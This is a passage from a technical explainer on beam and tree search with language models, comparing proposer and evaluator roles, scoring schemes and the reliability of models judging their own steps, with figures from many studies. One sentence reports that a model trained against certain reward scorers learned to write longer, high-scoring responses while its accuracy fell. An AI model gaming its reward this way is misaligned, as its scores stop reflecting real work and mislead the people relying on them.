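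In this puzzle, the larger models were much better at proposing moves but hardly better at evaluating them. When the oracle evaluated moves, Llama-3.1-70B outperformed the 8-billion-parameter version as a proposer, and its lead grew as the oracle became more accurate. When the oracle proposed moves, these two models and a third with 27 billion parameters did almost equally well as evaluators.

The researchers then used real models as both proposer and evaluator: the slightly older Llama 3 models and Google's Gemma 2B. The search kept five states and produced several answers for each puzzle. The percentages are the average share of those answers that were correct, so they aren't directly comparable with the 74% that Yao and colleagues reported.

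| Proposer | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Search, 2B evaluator | Search, 8B evaluator | Search, 70B evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.3% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 33.4% | 33.8% |

With the 8B proposer, beam search did worse than asking for the answer directly, whichever model evaluated the steps. With the 70B proposer, an 8B evaluator did almost as well as a 70B one, so a user could save money by using the smaller model to evaluate steps.

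The same study used a logic puzzle called Knights and Knaves, in which three characters make statements and the solver must work out who always lies. Each step settles whether one character is a liar, so there are only two possible conclusions, and a weak proposer does less harm. Search helped both Llama 3.1 proposers here, raising the 8B model from about 18% to 21% and the 70B model from 40% to 52%. The size of the evaluator again made almost no difference.

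Yao and colleagues had run a similar swap on the Game of 24 in 2023:

| | GPT-4 evaluates | GPT-3.5 evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 proposes** | 74% | 64% |
| **GPT-3.5 proposes** | 31% | 19% |

In the Game of 24, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator lowered the success rate by 10 to 12 percentage points, while replacing it as the proposer lowered the rate by 43 to 45. Yao and colleagues concluded that generating steps was the bottleneck in this game.

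The quality of the evaluator still matters. With the 2B evaluator, the 70B proposer did no better than with an ordinary chain of thought, so the evaluator has to reach some minimum standard before search helps. The success rate also kept rising as the oracle evaluator became more accurate, so better judgement would have helped, but the larger models didn't provide it. The Game of 24 may also make small evaluators look better than they are, since judging three numbers takes only a little arithmetic. A study that held the proposer fixed on other tasks found the evaluator decisive.

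## How the model scores partial solutions

Once the proposer has filled the pool, the program needs a score for each state to sort them. A designer can derive the score from the language model's text or from its token probabilities. The choice affects how finely the scores distinguish states and how much they vary from one call to the next.

### Verdicts in words and marks out of ten

The weighted labels in the Game of 24 (20 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0.001 for "impossible") work with any model that follows instructions, because the program only needs the text of the reply. The model can also work through the problem before giving a label.

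A single verdict sorts states into three groups. Three verdicts allow ten different totals, so a pool of 40 states still contains many ties.

The Hugging Face walkthrough calls the weights "ad hoc". Under them, one "sure" is enough for a dead end to outrank a viable state with three verdicts of "likely". Suppose the model wrongly calls a dead end "sure" 10% of the time. Sampling three verdicts per state instead of one raises the share of dead ends with at least one "sure" from 10% to 27%. It also helps viable states. If the model spots the solution 40% of the time, the share with at least one "sure" rises from 40% to 78%. Extra verdicts therefore act more like extra attempts to find the solution than like an average. That is reasonable when a "sure" comes with an equation that proves it, but riskier when it rests only on the model's impression.

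Evenly spaced weights make the score behave more like an average. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) studies models that take images as well as text. A separate model rates each step as "excellent", "good", "fair", "poor" or "bad", worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The program adds the logarithms of these values, which is the same as multiplying them as if they were probabilities. Three ratings of "good" give 0.42, while two of "excellent" and one of "fair" give 0.5. A single "bad" makes the product zero, regardless of how later steps are rated.

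Beam search did not help much in that study. On MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures, it scored below a single chain of thought for all five models tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored 81.5% with beam search and 84.8% with a single chain of thought. The open models could also use text likelihood as the score, so the rating scale explains at most part of the poor results.

A scale from 1 to 10 allows finer distinctions, and the average of five scores can take 46 values, but a model that gives almost every reasonable step a 7 or an 8 is effectively using two levels. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 score finished passages of writing this way, five times each, and the five scores had a standard deviation of about 0.56. The average of five scores therefore has a standard error of about 0.25, so two passages' averages would need to differ by roughly 0.7 before chance became an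 unlikely explanation.

Averaging the verdicts helps only if each reply is sampled separately. According to the walkthrough, Hugging Face's service caches replies and returns the same one when a request is repeated, so all three verdicts will be identical unless the user turns caching off. A temperature near 0 has much the same effect.

The outcome of a search varies between runs, even with three verdicts per state. Yao (2023) reports in *tree of thought llm*, the repository for the released code, that a rerun of the Game of 24 search solved 69% of the puzzles instead of 74%, and attributes the difference to randomness in GPT-4's output. The proposals vary as well as the verdicts, so variation in the scores may explain only part of the difference.

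### Votes among states

Some states are hard to score individually. For example, deciding which of five story plans is best is easier than deciding whether one plan deserves a 6 or a 7. The program can instead put all the candidates into one prompt, have the model choose the most promising, and repeat this several times. A state's score is the number of times the model chooses it.

Voting needs no token probabilities, but the prompt grows with the pool, and the scores are only relative. Four votes out of five may go to the best state in a hopeless pool, so a program can't use votes to decide whether to give up on a branch. Ties are also common when the candidates are similar. If each vote were equally likely to go to any of five candidates, five votes would produce a tie for first place about a third of the time. Votes also do little to rank the states below first place. When four of the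 five go to one state, a beam of 3 has to fill its last place from states that received no votes. Voting is best suited to a beam of 1, the width Yao and colleagues used.

In one task from Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 had to write a passage of four short paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence. The four sentences were unrelated; one set was about handstands, the smell of space, sign language and how people see each other. GPT-4 wrote five plans and voted on them five times, and the program kept the plan with the most votes. GPT-4 then wrote five passages from that plan and chose one by voting in the same way.

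On the ten-point scale, the searched passages had a mean coherence of 7.56, compared with 6.93 for passages written with a chain of thought. GPT-4 both gave these scores and cast the votes in the search, so the search may partly have selected the kind of passage that GPT-4 scores highly. A comparison by people is better evidence. In 100 pairs, they preferred the searched passage 41 times and the chain-of-thought passage 21 times, and found the two similarly coherent 38 times. If the two methods were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The judges were some of the paper's authors, but they didn't know which method had produced each passage.

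Revision without a search gave slightly better results. When GPT-4 wrote a passage directly and then revised it up to five times, the mean mark rose from 6.19 to 7.67. The experiment shows that a model's votes can pick out better writing, but it does not show that a tree search is needed to produce it.

### Probabilities as scores

Xie and colleagues took the score from the model's probabilities instead of its reply. Their evaluation prompt shows the problem and the steps so far, and follows the newest step with a question whether it is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is the probability that the model's next token is "A":

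*C*(*z*ᵢ) = P("A" | evaluation prompt, *x*, *z*₁ … *z*ᵢ).

This scoring method takes one short call and gives a value on a continuous scale, so exact ties are rare. Repeating the call returns practically the same value, so there is no sampling noise to average out, though the value may still be wrong.

The program needs token probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-4 at the time. So to compare GPT-4 with Codex as an evaluator, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 score each step 0 or 1 three times and took the average, which can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If GPT-4 would give a step a 1 half the time, the average of three scores has a standard error of 0.29, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 100 scores. In one worked example, GPT-4 was better than Codex at locating the line with the logical error, but its three scores for that line varied considerably.

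A less obvious drawback of using the probability of "A" is that Codex has to choose the letter before writing any reasoning about the step, because the worked examples in the prompt put the letter first and any explanation after it. In the Game of 24, the model writes the arithmetic before giving a verdict of "sure". A designer could let the model reason first and then measure the probability of its final letter, but that probability would depend on which reasoning the model happened to write, so repeated sampling would become useful again.

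Scoring a step by the likelihood of its own text takes even less computation, since it needs no extra call. Ahmadpour and colleagues used this likelihood as one way to score steps from open models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Deductive Beam Search* that it cannot establish whether a step follows from what came before. Xie and colleagues also found that *C* separated right chains from wrong ones better than text probability did. The difference between right and wrong chains was substantial for arithmetic but negligible for commonsense questions.

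Text likelihood also depends on length. A step of 8 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a likelihood of 0.43. A step of 20 tokens at 0.95 each has a likelihood of 0.36, even though each of its tokens is more probable. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the penalty for length, but then long stretches of predictable text can raise a step's score.

| Score | What it needs | Possible values | Ties | Use of repeated sampling |
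|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label with a weight | Text output | 3 for one verdict, 10 for three | Common | Depends on the weights |
| Mark from 1 to 10 | Text output | 10 for one mark, 46 for an average of five | Common if marks bunch together | Reduces noise |
| Vote | Text output, with all candidates in one prompt | 0 to 5 for five votes | Common among similar states | Separates close candidates |
| Probability of "A" | Token probabilities and a short extra call | Continuous | Rare | Almost none |
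| Likelihood of the text | Token probabilities | Continuous | Rare | None |

Some scorers for models trained to reason at length use the model's internal activations, which requires even more access.

### Correct steps and promising states

The papers by Xie and Yao differ in what the model judges, as well as in the format of the score. Xie and colleagues prompt the model to judge whether a step is correct. In the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues prompt it to judge the prospects of the whole state, based on whether the remaining numbers can still make 24.

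A step can follow correctly from the line before it even when the partial solution has no chance of success, as an example in Xie and colleagues' evaluation prompt shows. Allison buys CDs at $7 each, pays $4 shipping for the whole order, and spends $60 in total, so she buys (60 − 4) / 7 = 8 CDs. The sample solution wrongly adds shipping to every CD, divides 60 by 11 to get 5.45, and concludes that the answer is 5. The prompt labels the final step (A), correct, with a note that the number itself is wrong.

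The labelling is also inconsistent. In the same example, the division 60 / 11 = 5.45 is labelled (B) because of the mistake about shipping, even though the division is right. A model could learn from these examples either to count inherited errors against a step or to ignore them.

The opposite case appears in the data Zhu and colleagues used to train their verifier, a small separate model that scores whether each step follows from the text before it. In one problem, Randy spends $10 on lunch and then a quarter of his remaining money on a $5 ice cream. A first step stating that he started with 20 + 10 = 30 dollars gives the right answer, but it counts as an error in their data because no earlier step derived the 20. A search should reject such a step if it needs a rigorous proof, but keep it if it only needs a correct answer.

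A step can also be correct but useless. "The total bill was $60" is true of Allison's order, but it only repeats the question. An evaluator that judges only correctness would give it the highest score, and a beam could fill up with such steps.

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, measured usefulness directly. They cut solutions off at various points and gave the openings, or prefixes, to small language models to finish. If *q*(*x*, *p*) is the share of attempts at problem *x* that succeed after prefix *p*, and *q*(*x*, ∅) is the share that succeed from scratch, the gain is

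*g*(*x*, *p*) = *q*(*x*, *p*) − *q*(*x*, ∅).

If a model solves a problem 30% of the time from scratch and 70% of the time after a certain opening, that opening's gain is 0.4. An opening that only repeats the question should have a gain near zero, and a misleading opening has a negative gain.

Each measurement took 48 attempts, eight from each of six models, which is far too many to run during a search. Zhou and colleagues therefore used the measurements to build 280,000 comparisons between prefixes and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which prefix in a pair was more useful. This scorer is trained separately, so its results don't show how well a model can predict its own success. The table gives its accuracy in beam search on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The preceding column is for a conditional reward model, another trained scorer that links each step's score to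 the final outcome.

| Proposer | Solutions started | Process reward model | Conditional reward model | Gain-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 4 | 66.4% | 67.6% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 100 | 69.2% | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 | 43.2% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 | 23.0% | 65.6% | 73.6% |

The gain-based model was best in every row, but probably not because of the subtraction in the formula. For a given problem and solver, the success rate from scratch is the same for every prefix, so ranking states by gain gives the same order as ranking them by *q*(*x*, *p*), the chance of success. The subtracted rate also cancels out in the training data, because both prefixes in a pair come from the same problem.

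The comparison also isn't a clean test of usefulness against correctness, because the process reward model learned from Math-Shepherd, a dataset whose step labels likewise come from checking whether continuations reached the right answer. The advantage may come partly from learning by comparison, or from measuring success with six models instead of one. The results do support training a scorer on finely measured chances of success, whether that target is called usefulness or correctness.

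How promising a partial solution is also depends on which model has to continue from it. Zhou and colleagues found that their scorer worked better for Llama-3.1-8B when they gave more weight to measurements from their weaker models, and better for Qwen2.5-32B when they gave more weight to those from the stronger ones. A hint that helps a weak model may add nothing for a strong one, and an evaluator that only checks correctness doesn't account for this difference.

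### Combining judgement with text probability

Xie and colleagues used both of their available numbers. If *P*(*z*ᵢ) is the probability of the text of step *i* given everything before it, the score of a chain is

score(*z*₁ … *z*ₜ) = ∏ᵢ *C*(*z*ᵢ)^λ · *P*(*z*ᵢ)^(1−λ).

The weight λ runs from 0, where only text probability counts, to 1, where only the model's judgement counts. Xie and colleagues set it to 0.5 for every dataset, which makes each step's contribution the square root of *C* × *P*.

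For a worked case, take a problem that appears in their paper. Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the task is to find their combined weight. Suppose the proposer offers two ways of calculating Alex's weight, with invented probabilities:

| Candidate step | *C* | *P* | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 125 + 2 = 502 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
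| 125 + 3 × 125 − 2 = 498 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

The first candidate is an equation in a familiar form but with the wrong sign. The second is correct but writes the calculation in an unusual way, so the model gives its text a lower probability. With a beam of 1, the search would keep the wrong step at λ = 0 and the correct one at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5 the correct step scores slightly higher, but it would score lower than the wrong step if λ were below about 0.48.

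The paper gives two inconsistent versions of the formula, which matters to anyone reimplementing the method. The main text attaches λ to *P* and 1 − λ to *C*, while the appendix does the reverse. In the paper's ablation, an experiment that removes one part at a time, λ = 1 means judgement alone, which matches the appendix and the formula above. The two versions are identical at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.3, the appendix's version would keep the wrong equation for Alex's weight, and the main text's version would keep the right one.

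In the GSM8K experiment with Codex, each line of a program was one step. The search kept five states and sampled 16 next steps from each, for a total of 80 candidates.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One program, no search | 72.0% |
| Search with judgement alone (λ = 1) | 74.5% |
| Search with text probability alone (λ = 0) | 77.1% |
| Search with both (λ = 0.5) | 80.2% |

These figures are for a single final chain, where the search kept the highest-scoring states in each round. A variant of the method selects the states partly at random. When Codex reasoned in ordinary sentences instead of code, the combined score raised accuracy from 65.6% to 71.9%.

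Searching by text probability alone, without self-evaluation, added 5.1 of the 8.2 points of improvement. Adding the model's judgement contributed the other 3.1. With 1,319 problems, each percentage has a margin of error of about two points, so the lead of text probability over judgement alone could be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the combined score's larger lead over judgement alone.

Surprisingly, judgement did no better alone, even though it was better at separating right chains from wrong ones. This is possibly because the separation test pooled chains from many problems. A score can do well on that test by being high on easy problems and low on hard ones, but a beam search has to compare states of the same problem. If Codex gave most of the 80 candidates a similarly high *C*, text probability may have helped choose among them.

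The two numbers also have different weaknesses. *P* mostly reflects how natural the text is. Xie and colleagues observed that *C* was a better indicator of logical errors than *P*, including errors carried over from earlier steps, but that clumsy variable names could lower it in a correct program, as could hedges such as "it seems" in free text.

### Combining the scores of several steps

When the evaluator scores steps one at a time, the program has to combine the results into a score for the state. It can multiply the step scores, take the lowest, average them, or use only the latest. Suppose a model gives every sound step 0.95 and recognises an error with a score of 0.2:

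| Chain | Product | Minimum | Mean | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sound steps | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 sound steps | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| An error, then 4 sound steps | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| An error, then 9 sound steps | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Multiplying the step scores is the natural choice if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, because the product is then the probability that the whole chain is correct. Xie et al. and Zhu et al. both multiply. Using this rule with their trained verifier, Zhu et al. raised Llama-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K to 58.3%, from 41.7% when the model always took the most likely next token.

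A model may give 0.95 to any sound step, however small, so splitting the same argument into more steps lowers the product of its step scores. A chain of 40 sound steps would score 0.13, lower than a five-step chain that begins with an error.

Taking the minimum avoids most of this penalty, because extra steps at 0.95 don't lower the score. Noisy scores still create some bias against longer chains, which are more likely to include a step that scores low by chance. The minimum also doesn't distinguish a chain with one doubtful step from a chain with six.

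The mean has the opposite bias. Correct but trivial steps dilute the effect of an error, which is why the flawed ten-step chain in the table scores higher than the flawed five-step one. This rule would therefore favor a proposer that pads its solutions.

Using only the latest score removes any direct effect of length, but it is safe only if that score covers the whole state. In the Grace and Alex problem, the step after the wrong equation might be 502 + 125 = 627. The addition is right, so an evaluator that checks each step in isolation would rate it as highly as 498 + 125 = 623, and the latest score would not reflect the earlier error. Scoring a state's prospects avoids this problem, because an uncorrected error makes them poor however good the last line is. Yao and colleagues can therefore rank Game of 24 states by their latest score alone.

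Multiplying estimates of a state's chance of success across rounds would be a mistake, because each estimate already reflects the earlier steps and the product counts them again. If a state has had a 0.5 chance of success for three rounds, its chance is still 0.5, but the product would be 0.125.

In a plain beam search, all states in a round contain the same number of steps, so a penalty per step often cancels out. The penalty matters when finished solutions stay in the beam and compete with unfinished ones, or when the program compares answers of different lengths at the end. Scoring by text likelihood penalizes longer wording in every round, because even two versions of the same step rarely have the same number of tokens.

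The scorer itself can also introduce a bias towards length. Zhou and colleagues used several trained scorers as rewards for further training a model. When the reward came from the process reward model or from a scorer trained to predict value, the model learned to write longer responses that earned high scores, but its accuracy fell. Training with the gain-based scorer remained stable. That scorer's training data included pairs of prefixes, taken from different solutions, whose lengths differed by no more than 5%, so length was a poor guide to which prefix was better.

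## How reliable self-evaluation is, and how reliable it must be

When a model scores its own steps, the check is not independent. Suppose a shop takes 20% off a €100 coat and then another 10% off the reduced price, which brings it to €72. A model that adds the two percentages writes 100 − 30 = 70. If the program then prompts the model to check this step, the model makes the same mistake again and approves it.

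An evaluator loses most of its value if it approves many wrong steps. Suppose half of a model's steps are right, and the evaluator approves 90% of the right ones. If it also approves 20% of the wrong ones, 82% of the approved steps are right. If it approves 60% of the wrong ones, that figure falls to 60%, only ten percentage points better than with no evaluator.

### Slips, shared blind spots and favouritism

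Some evaluation errors vary randomly from one call to the next. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 expressions that equal 24 and had it calculate each value and judge whether the expression was correct. It calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct, so some verdicts contradicted its own arithmetic. These errors are probably random, and taking a majority vote over a few more verdicts would often correct them.

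Repeating an evaluation does not remove errors that the proposer and evaluator share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers to a standard set of tests as the key for grading other models. Each judge overestimated models weaker than itself, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. A model that graded its own answers this way would get full marks. The overestimation was largest for models from the judge's own provider or family.

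A model may also favour its own text, whether or not the text contains a mistake. This is hard to measure, because a poor judge that approves wrong answers from every model will also approve many of its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore reran four earlier experiments on self-preference with an added baseline for the quality of the judge. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that models accepted their own answers more readily than other models' answers, and that this preference was stronger on average when the answers were wrong.

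A uniform bias toward the model's own text would not harm a plain beam search, because the same model wrote every candidate and all of them would get the same bonus. A larger bonus for wrong answers moves wrong states up the ranking.

Fluent wording can have a similar effect, as some chains published by Xie and colleagues show. One question was whether the Norse goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite. The expected answer is yes, because Athena was a goddess of war, Aphrodite of love, and Freya of both. Codex generated one chain that answered no because Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek. Both facts are true and the chain reads smoothly, so Codex gave it a high score for correctness. Another chain reached the right answer in hedged sentences and scored low. A beam of width 1 choosing between the two by this score would have kept the wrong one.

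Codex also scored a correct program low. In the problem, two people use 1/4 and 1/2 of a 364-yard skein of yarn. The program added the fractions, multiplied by 364 and got the right answer, 273. But it stored the sum of the fractions, 0.75, as `total_yards`, and Xie and colleagues attribute the low score to this poor variable naming. The name is wrong, but a search judged only on its final answer should keep the program.

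On commonsense questions, where the scores barely separated right chains from wrong ones, the search helped less than on GSM8K. It raised Codex's accuracy from 73.2% to 77.2% on StrategyQA, a set of questions like the one about Freya, and from 77.9% to 78.6% on another commonsense set. On sports questions, where there was little room to improve, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.4%.

### The accuracy that tree search needed

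Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, simulated evaluators of chosen accuracy to find out how good an evaluator has to be. CodeLlama-13B, an open model for code, wrote Python programs for GSM8K problems and SQL queries for English questions from Spider and Bird, a task called text-to-SQL. The simulated evaluator compared the result of each program or query with the correct one to get a score *s*, then returned *s* with probability τ and 1 − *s* otherwise.

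Chen and colleagues used these evaluators in three methods. Re-ranking, their name for best-of-N, chose among five complete programs. Iterative correction revised complete programs for up to ten rounds. Tree search built a program one line or one SQL clause at a time.

Tree search did worse than both other methods on all three datasets when τ was 0.8 or below. Its results improved sharply between 0.8 and 0.9, and it began to overtake the other methods from about 0.9. Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. On text-to-SQL, every method needed an accuracy of around 80% to beat a single query written without search.

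They then measured how accurate real models were as evaluators. Each test paired a correct program with a wrong one, and the evaluator passed if it gave the correct program the higher score, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 54.0% | 44.6% | 48.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B, judging its own programs | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
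| CodeLlama-13B, trained to judge | 69.7% | 62.1% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

These percentages are roughly comparable with τ. Suppose scores are either 0 or 1. The simulated evaluator ranks a pair correctly if it inverts neither score, which has probability τ², and produces a tie if it inverts exactly one, which has probability 2τ(1 − τ). If a coin toss settles ties, the accuracy on pairs is τ² + τ(1 − τ) = τ.

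Only GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K exceeded 90% accuracy as an evaluator, and Chen and colleagues did not run a search with it because of the cost. When CodeLlama-13B evaluated its own work on Spider, accuracy fell from 62.3% with a single query to 57.5% with re-ranking and 55.5% with tree search. On GSM8K, accuracy was 39.4% with a single query, 39.7% with re-ranking and 41.0% with tree search, though the tree search figure came from only 100 problems.

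In half of 50 misjudged pairs from Bird, CodeLlama-13B preferred a query that would not even run. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was given the result of executing each query, its evaluation accuracy rose to 90.0% on Spider and 89.2% on Bird. Even so, tree search did not clearly beat re-ranking, scoring 66.0% against 67.0% on Spider and 22.7% against 22.3% on Bird.

An accuracy of 90% on a fixed set of pairs was therefore not enough. One likely reason is that a search keeps producing new programs and favours whichever ones the evaluator overrates. Another is that the simulated evaluator made its errors at random, while a real model that misreads a question will tend to misjudge every program for it in the same way. Chen and colleagues also looked at 28 Spider questions that, with their best evaluator, re-ranking got right and tree search got wrong. In 17, the evaluator scored a wrong query above a correct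 one, and in the other 11, the search stopped before it found a correct query.

Unlike a plain beam search, their tree search stored every partial program and could return to any of them. To score a new step, the model wrote several complete programs from it, and the step received the highest score among them. Chen and colleagues chose this design partly because, in early trials, models struggled to judge unfinished programs. A plain beam search has to judge unfinished work and cannot return to dropped states, so it may need an even better evaluator. But it also keeps several states in each round, so a single misjudgement does less harm. The 90% figure is best read as a result about one kind of search with one proposer.

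### GPT-4 against a checker that makes no mistakes

Stechly and colleagues compared self-checking with checking by a program that is always right. They used four kinds of problem, with 100 examples of each:

- the Game of 24, with the same puzzles that Yao and colleagues used
- graph colouring, in which no two connected points may have the same colour
- Blocksworld, in which the solver plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks
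- Mystery Blocksworld, the same task with the names of objects and actions disguised

GPT-4 wrote a complete solution, then judged and criticised it in response to a separate prompt. If GPT-4 rejected the solution, it tried again with all earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In the comparison, a program judged each solution and gave GPT-4 only the verdict of right or wrong.

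| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | A program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% |

Self-checking helped only in Blocksworld. The gains with the checking program came mostly from its reliable verdicts, because more detailed feedback made little difference outside Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, pointing out the first error raised success to 87%. When GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the same prompt up to 15 times until the program accepted an answer, it solved 28%, 40%, 68% and 9% of the problems in the four sets.

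A separate test shows how GPT-4's verdicts went wrong. The last column gives the accuracy of a judge that rejects every solution, calculated from the number of wrong solutions in each test.

| Task | Accuracy | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 87.0% | 10.4% | 20.7% | 74.9% |
| Graph colouring | 72.4% | 6.5% | 95.8% | 76.4% |
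| Blocksworld | 71.8% | 18.6% | 15.5% | 69.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 79.6% | 0.5% | 97.1% | 79.4% |

In Mystery Blocksworld, the judge was almost 80% accurate even though it rejected nearly every correct plan. In graph colouring, GPT-4 was less accurate than a judge that rejects every solution. Accuracy therefore means little unless we also know what share of the solutions were correct.

In the Game of 24 too, if 5% of GPT-4's answers are right and its verdicts have the error rates in the table, only about 29% of the answers it approves are right. It approves a tenth of the wrong answers, and wrong answers are so common that these outnumber the correct ones it approves.

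Yet the beam search of Yao and colleagues, which also relied on GPT-4's own verdicts, solved 74% of the same puzzles. A single wrong approval ended the attempt in the experiment by Stechly and colleagues, but in a beam of 5 it takes up only one place, and the other four states can still lead to a solution. A beam search also only needs to rank the states, so an evaluator that scores every state too low can still work if it gives the right ones slightly better scores than the rest.

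A reliable verifier can still improve beam search a lot. *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests beam search with a language model as the evaluator, with and without an added rule-based verifier. Averaged over GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the verifier raised the success rate from 54% to 79% in the Game of 24 and from 45% to 90% on small crosswords. The average number of states visited hardly changed. In Blocksworld, beam search solved no problems with or without the verifier, though a single chain of thought solved 17.5% of them. A verifier can't select a correct plan that the proposer never generated or that the search has already dropped.

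### Which role holds the search back

Chen and colleagues found that the evaluator was decisive, while *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* found that the proposer mattered more. The researchers behind the latter study point out that Chen and colleagues tested only one proposer. But the two results are compatible, because a search needs both a viable step in the pool and an evaluator that picks it. Consider a single round with a beam of 1:

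| Chance that the pool has a viable step | Chance that the evaluator then picks one | Success | With a perfect evaluator | With a viable step always in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 27% | 30% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 57% | 95% | 60% |

In the first row, hardly anything is gained by improving the evaluator. In the second, hardly anything is gained by improving the proposer.

For small models, the Game of 24 is closer to the first row, because they rarely propose viable opening moves and only have to judge a few numbers. Text-to-SQL is closer to the second. With a perfect evaluator, re-ranking solved 71.0% of the Spider questions, so CodeLlama-13B must have written at least one correct query for that many. When the model evaluated its own queries, re-ranking solved 57.5%. On GSM8K, the figures were 64.1% with a perfect evaluator and 39.7% with the model as evaluator.

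Chen and colleagues varied the evaluator's accuracy directly, while the Game of 24 comparison used a larger evaluator that judged hardly any better. The evaluator's accuracy can therefore limit the search even if a larger evaluator doesn't improve the results. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* tested search with a simulated evaluator on Knights and Knaves puzzles. The search often did worse than a chain of thought and overtook it only when the evaluator was highly accurate, much as Chen and colleagues had found.

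Whether tree search helps also depends on what it is compared with. Chen and colleagues asked whether it beats re-ranking with the same evaluator. That is a higher bar than beating a single chain of thought, so a search could easily outperform a single chain without outperforming re-ranking.

### How newer models judge their own answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems. Models judged complete solutions of their own, of other models in their family, and of models from other families. The study measures the benefit of a verifier *V* to a solver *S* as

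gain(*S*, *V*) = precision(*S*, *V*) − accuracy(*S*),

where precision is the share of approved solutions that are right. In the example at the start of this section, the gain is 32 points if the evaluator approves 20% of the wrong steps, and 10 points if it approves 60%.

Models gained most when a model from another family checked their solutions, and least when they checked their own. Better solvers were more accurate judges overall, but they approved more of their own family's wrong solutions, including their own, than weaker solvers did. They approved slightly fewer wrong solutions from other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more of each other's mistakes they approved, as would be expected if they shared blind spots.

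Training for reasoning widened the difference. It made Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 much better at solving problems and less likely to reject correct solutions, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models have less to gain from evaluating their own solutions because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that missed a mistake while checking its work may well miss it again when it evaluates the finished solution.

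The kind of problem also matters. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is far easier than filling it in. Checking a matrix product is not much easier than computing it, and checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. Across all pairs of models, gains were largest in mathematics, Sudoku and formal logic, and smaller on questions that depend on knowledge.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two kinds of question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a second pass in which the model checked its answer often predicted correctness better than the average likelihood of the answer's tokens. On questions where the main danger was a fluent but false answer, the results varied between models and sometimes between wordings of the prompt. The advantage on ARC-Challenge shrank when the second pass was compared with a better likelihood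 score. Larger models did not reliably do better.

### How well newer models find wrong steps

In beam search, the evaluator has to judge individual steps, which is a different task from judging a finished answer. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests step-level judgment on solutions that leading models wrote to recent olympiad problems. It counts a step as wrong if the step contains a mistake or builds on an earlier mistake. This criterion suits beam search, which has to avoid any state that rests on an error.

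*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models on this test and reports balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps that a judge flags and the share of sound steps that it leaves alone. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 and GLM-5.2, an open model, 69.4. In earlier tests on the same problems, the best process reward models scored between 35 and 60. Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps.

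Balanced F1 can be roughly converted to the accuracy on pairs that Chen and colleagues measured. If a judge's verdicts on a sound step and a wrong step are independent, and ties are broken at random, its accuracy on pairs is the average of the share of sound steps it accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects. That gives about 84% for GPT-5.4 and 76% for Opus 4.6.

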